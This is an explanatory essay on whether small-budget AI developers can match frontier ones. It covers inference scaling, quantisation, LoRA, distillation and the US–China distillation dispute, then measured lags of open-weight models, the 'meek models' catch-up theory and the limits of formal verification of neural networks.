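A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 27 independent attempts. A model limited to two attempts would need about a 76 percent chance on each to match that.

Extra attempts are useful only if someone can pick out the right one. A programmer can run tests on code, and Lean can check a proof, but there is no similar way to check a guess at the last word of a passage. The 49.9 percent is therefore what the small model could achieve with a perfect checker. The model can also write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which needs no checker. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, note that accuracy tends to rise by equal steps each time the computation is multiplied by the same factor, so the last few points can take a lot of computation.

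*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a 2025 case in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model performed about as well as o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its high setting. The Qwen3 model used recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines several of its own attempts into better ones. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. It says extra computation can make up for a weaker model only "within limits", since more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving a problem.

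Having a small model reason at length before answering moves computation from training to use. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 50,000 tokens before answering performs 8 × 10^14 operations. A 70-billion-parameter model that answers in 1,000 tokens performs 1.4 × 10^14, less than a fifth as many. The extra computation is worthwhile for a researcher with one hard problem, but not for a company with millions of routine questions. Long reasoning also makes training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do, which matters for laws that count only training compute.

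### Running part of a network at a time

A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 reduces computation by using only some of its parameters for each token. The network selects a few subnetworks, called experts, and adds up their outputs. During training, each token updates only the experts selected for it. The developer has to spread tokens fairly evenly across the experts, since otherwise a few get most of the tokens and the rest learn little.

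In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) tested two Qwen models on 172 competitive programming problems, scored out of 100 with partial credit. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion for each token, scored 35.0. Qwen3.8-27B scored 30.4. The Flash model did better with less than a quarter of the arithmetic per token, but it has to store almost five times as many parameters. The two models may have been trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the result came from the design.

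The method suits companies better than individuals, because thousands of users keep nearly all the experts busy and share the cost of the memory.

Unlike most of the other methods, this one reduces the computation in the training run itself. But the richest developers can use it too, so a bigger budget is still an advantage.

### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Developers usually release each parameter as a 16-bit number. Quantisation rounds these numbers so that they take up less memory. A program takes a small group of parameters, say 32, and finds the largest. If that is 0.70, the program can store one shared scale of 0.10 for the group and each parameter as a whole number between −7 and 7, which fits in 4 bits. A parameter of 0.23 becomes 2, which the chip later multiplies by the scale to get 0.20.

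Storing a 16-bit scale for each group adds half a bit per parameter. Even with this overhead, Qwen3-8B shrinks from 16 GB to about 4.5 GB, which fits on a cheap graphics card. DeepSeek-V3's parameters would fit on five H100 chips instead of 17. Smaller parameters also make a model run faster for a single user, because the chip spends most of its time fetching them from memory.

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits increases the rounding error. Its effect depends on the model and the task. According to *How do models lose weight without crying?*, a page by a small research group called Deus Experiments, a copy of Qwen3.8-27B at 36 percent of the 16-bit file size completed 77.8 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while the full model completed 74.7 percent. The group made the copy for this kind of work, and its method can also remove parts of a network that a task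 doesn't need, so the result is little evidence about the effect of rounding alone. It is reasonable evidence that a much smaller file can be good enough for one job, but poor evidence that shrinking a model improves it.

Quantising a model after training doesn't reduce the cost of the training run, because the full model has to be trained first. A developer can reduce that cost by training in lower precision, as DeepSeek did for part of V3.

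### Retraining for one task

Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters takes several times as much memory as running it, because the training program has to store corrections for each one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, describes how it replaces each grid of parameters W with

W′ = W + γBA

LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving a weight matrix W unchanged and training two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is multiplied by a fixed scale γ and added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million parameters. A 4,096 by 16 matrix B and a 16 by 4,096 matrix A have 131,000 in total, or 0.8 percent as many. Schulman reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in a wider range of cases than expected. One possible reason is that post-training datasets are small and cover narrow subjects, so a model may need few parameters to learn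 them.

*RLiD* (2026) reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text form. The model completed 80 to 86 percent of the tasks after 11 to 14 chip-hours of reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead trained it to copy the choices of a model that had already learned the tasks, it completed 99.3 to 100 percent of games it had not seen before. Another two or three chip-hours of reinforcement learning kept it at that level, not counting the time spent training the model it copied.

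A few chip-hours are enough for fine-tuning only because someone has already trained a general model. Training even a small one, Qwen3-8B, took about 1.9 million chip-hours. Fine-tuning spreads the cost of that training over many uses but doesn't remove the need for it.

Sometimes a smaller model's skill comes from another system. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a 4-billion-parameter language model that plays chess at a grandmaster-level rating of 2697. Its developers built in a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, to read the board. Without that network, Queen lost all 32 of its games and its rating dropped to 514. The language model had learned the useful skill of turning the engine's judgement into moves and explanations. However, someone who saw only its size and rating would badly misjudge what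 4 billion parameters can learn about chess.

Developers can also improve a small model's performance without retraining it. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted each model's written instructions to its typical mistakes on a banking benchmark. One setup also sent difficult cases to a larger model. The paper's cost figures exclude developers' time, and the approach requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

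### Learning from a stronger model

How a developer distils a model depends on how much of the teacher it can see. A customer who can only ask questions can train the student on the teacher's written answers. A developer who runs the teacher can also use the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. If the text continues with "Paris", ordinary training pushes the student towards "Paris" and nothing else. A teacher that gives "Paris" 80 percent and "Lyon" 5 percent also provides information about which wrong answers are nearly right. The training program then minimises

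−Σ p(a) log q(a)

over all possible tokens a, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores each token of it.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study by Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to find out when this is worth doing. They count three costs. As an example, take a student with 8 billion parameters that learns from 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher the size of Chinchilla:

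| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |

The student's own training is only 6 percent of the total. Running the teacher accounts for almost three times as much, though a developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for other students.

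Busbridge and colleagues found that when a developer wants only one student and has no teacher, ordinary training produces a better model than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses, as a company's flagship model does. Even then, ordinary training catches up if the student has enough text and compute. Distillation still requires someone to train the teacher, but many students can share one teacher, and some of their owners avoid paying for its training.

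Busbridge and colleagues observed that beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it. Ma found an extreme case when using on-policy distillation to train Qwen3.5-9B, which initially scored 7.1 on the programming problems. The best teacher was a copy of the student that had been through further reinforcement learning and scored 14.7. With that teacher, the student scored 13.6 on average. With either of the two stronger Qwen3.8 models as teacher, the student's score fell below 4, and the median length of its reasoning fell from about 57,000 tokens to under 4,000.

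Making the successful teacher took about 1,243 chip-hours, 22 times as many as the 57 for teaching the student. When Ma spent a similar number of training tokens on reinforcement learning without a teacher, the student scored only 10.2. Distillation therefore made better use of the student's training tokens, but only if the compute used to make the teacher is left out. Ma ran each comparison just two or three times, although the teachers ranked in the same order in a second test, on competition mathematics with a different student.

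### The dispute over American models

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. They describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide customers' locations. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say that these companies broke the terms of use and got round limits on which countries could have access.

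China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Chen and Li, in the state-run *Global Times*, quote its view that distillation is a neutral and common practice, and point out that the agencies published no evidence. In July the ministry had already said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Hsiao (2026) also reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. This only partly answers the accusations, because the owners of those Chinese models published the weights for others to use, while American companies sell access to their models on terms that forbid using the answers to build a competitor.

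There is good evidence that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). People disagree more about how much it matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

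The agencies go further and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, which is hard to believe given the quantities involved. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, which DeepSeek still had to pay for. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects slower releases if it loses its overseas computing power, which would be odd if copied answers could replace chips. Copying a much stronger model can also fail. When Ma trained the 9-billion-parameter student on written solutions from Moonshot's Kimi K3, the student's score fell from 7.1 to 0.3. The Chinese companies' students are mostly far larger, so they may copy more successfully.

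A small amount of good post-training data can change a model a great deal, and it costs far less than the run that produced the teacher model. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $150,000, while the chip time for a run like Grok 4's costs at least $500 million. American developers have good reason to object when a competitor gets even part of the benefit of such a run for the price of the tokens.

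Like Casper and colleagues, the agencies object that DeepSeek's published training cost is incomplete, in their case because it omits the cost of the distilled data. The agencies' list of the models that DeepSeek copied covers late 2024 to mid-2025 and is supposed to explain how DeepSeek trained V3 and R1. But it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period and long after the first versions of V3 and R1. Those entries may refer to later updates of V3 and R1, or they may be mistakes.

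The agencies advise American companies to make distillation less rewarding by sharing information about suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers they give to customers they suspect of copying. Altered answers would make poor training data, but they would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake. A customer with a large automated workload can look much like a distiller.

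## Whether the gap between large and small budgets closes

In 2026 the best open-weight models were usually three to seven months behind the best closed ones, and the lag shows no clear trend. Whether the gap closes in the longer run depends on how people value capability. A developer with a small fixed budget eventually catches up on a test with a maximum score, but on a measure with no maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, a developer who keeps spending more can stay ahead or pull further away.

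### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from January to late May, the researchers took the open model with the highest score and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index on random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. This test is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when they instead required the open model to have the higher score.

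Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had been out for five months. The average gap over the period was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had previously estimated a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models had not been gaining ground on this index.

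A single measure can suggest that the gap is closing when a broader average does not. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and half-jokingly predicted that the lag would reach zero on that date. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, however, the lag had stayed flat at just under five months. When that date arrived, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

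Lags in hacking ability seem to be somewhat longer. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It also tested them on simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Both were shorter than most of the lags AISI measured in 2025, which ran from six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper to use. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

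AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. A joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. The tests differ, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July, but it doesn't suggest that the gap is closing either.

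### From open weights to small budgets

These lags compare models by whether anyone can download them, which is not the same as comparing budgets. Some open-weight models need a rack of data-centre chips to run. Their training runs have mostly been far smaller than those at the frontier, though, and Epoch AI's data allow a rough comparison:

| | Released | Training compute | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
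| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, released half a year after Grok 4, scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. It came within two points of GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of GPT-5's compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the scores are uncertain by several points. Even so, the reduction in compute over six months is much larger than ordinary estimates of algorithmic progress would predict. Matching an existing model takes less compute than reaching that level first, some followers train on the leaders' outputs, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently.

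In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card has 32 GB of memory, of which working memory and overhead take about 9 GB when the model handles 8,000 tokens at a time. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs more working memory, so by the same arithmetic only about 25 billion parameters fit.

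The lag was 6 to 7 months on two standard exams and a combined index, but just over 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. There, the small models were improving faster than the frontier, at 125 points a year compared with 80. The estimate is now old, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's work on the subject, has no later one for consumer cards.

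*Intelligence per Watt* (2025), by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and elsewhere, measures instead how much everyday work local models can do. They tested more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on a million real chat and reasoning requests. The share of requests that local models could answer accurately rose from 23.2 percent in 2023 to 71.3 percent in 2025. Accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold over the same period because both models and chips improved. Data-centre chips still gave at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips running the same model. Each request was a single question, so the results provide little evidence about the long tasks people now give to agents.

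### Why the true gap may be larger

Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI says a plausible reason is that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. It suspects that small models are especially prone to this. If so, models that run on a gaming card would lag behind the best models in real work for longer than the estimated 6 to 12 months.

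The other problem is that outsiders can't score a model a company hasn't released. *GLM-5.3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, says it is very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better internal models than their Chinese competitors. American companies often test a model for months before release, and Chinese developers can use that time to improve their own. The lag between release dates therefore understates the American lead. No public comparison would have included the internal version of Claude that proved VP ≠ VNP, for example.

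Whether to count unreleased models depends on the question. A hospital choosing a model can only use what is on sale, so the public lag is the one that matters to it. Someone who wants to know what a very large budget can achieve needs to add the delay before release. At least in hacking, though, the measured lag may be slightly too long, because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

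### The argument that small budgets catch up

Measured lags cover only a few years, during which open-weight developers were also raising their budgets. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) considers a harder case. A "meek" developer and a frontier developer each start by spending $1,000 on a training run in about 2017, when that was a frontier budget. The meek developer spends the same amount every year, while the frontier developer multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, close to the recent growth in compute spending at OpenAI (threefold) and Anthropic (fourfold).

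They take the prediction error from a scaling law of the Chinchilla kind:

error = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is effective compute, the first term is the avoidable error, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. If $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP at the start, the avoidable error is 0.85 for both developers.

Cheaper chips multiply what each dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and better methods multiply it by another 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year without any extra spending. The frontier developer's grows 3.92 × 3.57, or 14-fold. Raising these to the power −0.155 gives 0.81 and 0.66, so the avoidable error shrinks by 19 percent a year for one and 34 percent for the other. After t years the gap is

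0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

| Years | Avoidable error, meek | Avoidable error, frontier | Gap | Frontier compute relative to meek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 70 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 580 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 340,000 |
| 15 | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 200 million |

The gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years and then narrows. The frontier developer still removes a third of its avoidable error each year, but it has so little left that the meek developer, which removes a smaller share of a larger error, improves by more. By year 15 the gap is 0.03, although the frontier developer uses 200 million times as much compute.

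The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the older curves of Kaplan and colleagues, where error falls more slowly, the gap would take about ten years to peak. In this model, the gap would eventually close whatever the exponent, even if the frontier developer's spending grew faster.

Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only run models to catch up sooner than people who train them. They use a conservative estimate that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. At that rate, a user with a fixed budget per token can afford a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. A developer following the Chinchilla ratio increases the training text in proportion to the model's size, so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

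Real data gave the theory mixed support. On a multiple-choice exam, models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models at any price. When the researchers compared models by parameter count, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, but they call that evidence inconclusive.

The theory also assumes that developers train models to predict a fixed body of human text, from which models can learn only a limited amount. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result holds in those cases. Two models with similar average error can also differ greatly in a skill such as arithmetic, because only a few tokens in a large body of text depend on it.

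In the table, the meek developer's avoidable error at year 15 is only 0.03 higher, but it is 19 times as large. Whether the gap is closing therefore depends on whether users care about the difference, which has nearly disappeared, or the ratio, which has grown throughout.

### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

A year later, the same three researchers and two new colleagues took up this problem in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They no longer predict that meek models will catch up in general. They expect meek models to catch up in some fields and concentration to last in others, depending on which measure of performance matters.

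Let P(C) be performance with effective compute C. Both developers start with compute C₀. After time t, the developer with the smaller budget has a^t C₀ and the frontier developer has b^t C₀, where b > a > 1. A performance measure is called "meek" if the difference P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) shrinks to zero over time, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit.

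If a measure has no limit and grows reasonably regularly, the meek developer catches up if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, but not if it grows as fast or faster. Log log C itself grows extremely slowly. The logarithm of a^t C₀ is t log a + log C₀, and likewise for b. As t grows, the ratio of these two logarithms approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C approaches log(log b / log a), or about 0.66 with the growth rates in the earlier example.

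| How performance grows with compute | Example | What happens to the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approaches a ceiling | Score out of 100 | Shrinks to zero |
| As log log C | The boundary case | Settles at a constant |
| As log C | Number of nines of reliability (99 percent, 99.9 percent) | Grows by the same amount each year |
| As a power of C | Length of task a model can finish | Grows exponentially |

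Their main example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent will finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Suppose every step of a task can fail independently, and that a large model makes a tenth as many errors per step as a small one. Later both models improve tenfold:

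| | Small model | Large model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error per step, now | 1 percent | 0.1 percent | |
| Success on a 10-step task | 90.4 percent | 99.0 percent | 8.6 points |
| Longest task with a 50 percent chance of success | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Error per step, later | 0.1 percent | 0.01 percent | |
| Success on a 10-step task | 99.0 percent | 99.9 percent | 0.9 points |
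| Longest task with a 50 percent chance of success | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

The first engineer soon has little reason to pay for the large model, while the second has more reason than before, even though both are comparing the same two models. The numbers are invented, and they overstate the small model's progress because they have it improving as fast as the large one. On the Chinchilla curve, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. At the growth rates above, the frontier developer gets there in 1.7 years and the meek developer in 3.3.

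Chess programs can probably keep getting stronger for a long time, so a rating that measures their strength against other programs may have no practical ceiling. But a program on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat the champion gains nothing from a supercomputer.

Ceilings on performance don't help developers with smaller budgets where only rank matters, as when a contract goes to whichever model is best or attackers face defenders who are also improving. In these cases, as in financial trading, even a tiny lead can be worth a lot.

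The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open source, estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. The data come from METR, a non-profit that measures each task by how long it takes a person. Closed models' task lengths doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag means they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. When the best closed model manages 12 hours, the best open one manages about 7. If the lag stayed the same until closed models managed 120 hours, open ones would manage 69, and the gap would have grown from 5 hours to 51. Mozilla also estimates that open models' task lengths are doubling faster, every 3.9 months. That would close the gap if it continued,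 but the steady lags on other measures are a reason to doubt that it will.

A developer whose budget never grows would fall much further behind the frontier than today's open-weight developers. Fogelson and colleagues roughly project that such a developer would follow the frontier's path at 55 percent of its speed, so ten years after the two were level, it would be four and a half years behind. The open-weight models that stay within a few months of the frontier come from companies that keep raising their spending, so they are weak evidence that someone with a constant $1,000 could do the same.

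The theory describes the long run. Even on measures where the gap eventually shrinks, it grows first, and it grows for longer if frontier developers keep their best methods secret. But their spending can't outgrow their revenue forever. If customers stop paying more for better models, the difference in compute may stop growing.

The danger from a model often depends on whether it crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through a difficult step. Because the threshold is fixed, small budgets should eventually reach it. Models have already crossed some of these thresholds. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on versions that had not yet received them, for about $1,000 each. A larger budget would continue to help with quantities that have no obvious ceiling, such as how many targets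 an attacker can hit or how quickly.

### How fast methods improve, and for whom

Both papers rely on algorithmic progress reaching developers with small budgets, but estimates of its speed vary widely. Barnett's range of 3- to 60-fold improvement a year would put a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute about one to four years behind. The meek model's figure of 2.8 is just below that range.

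The figures vary partly because the lower ones cover only pre-training. They leave out the move to reasoning models, which by one estimate was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

Small budgets may not benefit as much as large ones from better training methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, with up to 29 million parameters, and removed one improvement at a time to measure how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested still left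 the total below a factor of 100.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help more in larger runs. The biggest was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a high error level, which even tiny models can reach, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the researchers' curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of a typical notable run in 2023, gives a factor of 352.

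Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to the Chinchilla ratio contributes another factor of 3.7 at that size, and the changes that work equally well at any size contribute a factor of 2.6. All the gains multiplied together come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total.

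For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that better methods may have brought a 20-fold gain over a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year, which is less than the 32-fold gain that cheaper chips would bring. If the meek developer in the earlier example improved at that rate instead of 2.8-fold a year, the gap in error would peak at 0.41 rather than 0.20, and would still be about 0.19 after 15 years. It would take some 33 years to fall to 0.03, which the original model reaches in 15. This is a pessimistic case, since the meek developer starts with 10,000 times more compute than this run used. Fogelson and colleagues point out that scale-dependent progress acts like faster growth in the frontier developer's spending, so it doesn't change which measures eventually converge, but a delay of nearly two decades matters a great deal for decisions made now.

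This disadvantage grows as the training budget shrinks. Training Qwen3-8B took over a hundred times more compute than the typical 2023 run in the study, so its developer already gets most of the transformer's benefit. A university group or hobbyist training a model from scratch on a few thousand dollars gets much less. Someone who downloads a finished model avoids the problem because another developer has paid for the large-scale training.

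Small developers may also find it harder to discover the next such improvement, because it could look unremarkable or even harmful in the experiments they can afford. If regulation or a lack of money stopped large runs from growing, the methods that small developers depend on might also improve more slowly.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate far from small experiments, and the factor of 352 is sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTMs. Their study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models and most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning. They make a good case that small budgets gained less over that decade than the headline rates suggest, but their results can't show whether the same is true of the methods that matter most today.

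## Whether smaller systems are easier to test

Testing a small model costs less than testing a large one because each trial takes less computation, but the results may still leave much unknown. Computer programs can now prove simple facts about networks with more than 100 million parameters, but they can't prove most of what a user would want to know about a language model of any size. Researchers have traced in detail how some models work, though they had to train those models in an unusual and expensive way. Tests of a small model's behaviour provide useful evidence about that model, but much weaker evidence about a larger one.

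### What a proof about a network covers

A proof covers every input in a chosen set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the guarantee as

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs and ψ is the property the output must have. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph as a cat. A proof of local robustness shows that the label stays the same however someone lightens or darkens the pixels, as long as no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. It doesn't cover larger changes or other photographs.

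To see why such proofs get expensive, take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

ReLU is a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose y is the sum of two ReLU outputs, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1. The simplest method tracks the range of each part. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU is at most 1, and so is the second. Adding them gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1 because the two terms are never positive at the same time, but the method doesn't account for this, since it treats them as independent.

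Splitting the problem into cases fixes it. If x is at most one half, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. If x is larger, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1, so y is at most 1 in both cases. But a network with n such units, each with its own input, can have 2^n combinations of cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 10^15 for fifty. When a property depends on how all the units act together, a program may have to check a large share of those combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids this rapid growth in the worst case.

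Good programs delay splitting by using better bounds. If the input z to a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output is at most the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, this gives x for the first term and 1 − x for the second. These add up to 1, so no splitting is needed. This works because both bounds are still expressed in terms of x. They are only approximate, since at x = ½ they allow y to be 1 when it is really 0, so harder properties need both better bounds and splitting.

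Simple bounds also get worse as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared line-based bounds with a version that fell back on simple ranges for part of the calculation. For a network with two layers of 256 units, the results were practically identical. With four layers, the lower bounds differed by 5.6, and with six they differed by 792, which would make the simpler version's bound useless for most purposes. Memory is another limit. The weights of one very wide layer in their experiments took about 4 GB, but checking a network built around it took almost 27 GB, because the program also has to store the bounds.

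### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for thirteen programs. The table shows the winner's results on five of the benchmarks. The winner was α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Result |
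| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Altering anything from one pixel to the whole image within set limits doesn't change the label | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | The generated picture shows a vehicle at roughly the requested distance | 8 proved and 12 refuted out of 21 |
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | The advice to the pilot meets safety rules | 139 proved and 47 refuted out of 186 |
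| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 123 of 200 proved |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its category | 418 proved and 662 refuted out of 1,080 |

The largest network, VGG-16, is about one fifty-eighth the size of Qwen3-8B. This comparison makes the state of the art look better than it is, because VGG-16 has a much simpler design than a language model. The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but Qwen3-8B has over 100,000 times as many parameters as any of them. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that proofs would be feasible, and the models label only about 60 percent of images correctly. Some of the image generators also contain a transformer, but only five input numbers are allowed to vary.

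One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems. That could be a real advance, but I'd be cautious. As Ladner and colleagues point out, the benchmark mostly leaves out problems with known counterexamples, so it is a poor way to catch a program that wrongly reports proofs.

ACT also gave ten answers elsewhere in the competition that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Eight of the thirteen programs, including the winner, gave at least one such answer, so how far a proof can be trusted depends on the software that produced it.

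The competition also allows a direct comparison of network sizes. Kaulen trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in width and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 checks per network.

| Images and size of allowed change | Undecided, standard width | Undecided, wider network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6 percent | 14.3 percent |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3 percent | 1.3 percent |
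| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4 percent | 4.0 percent |

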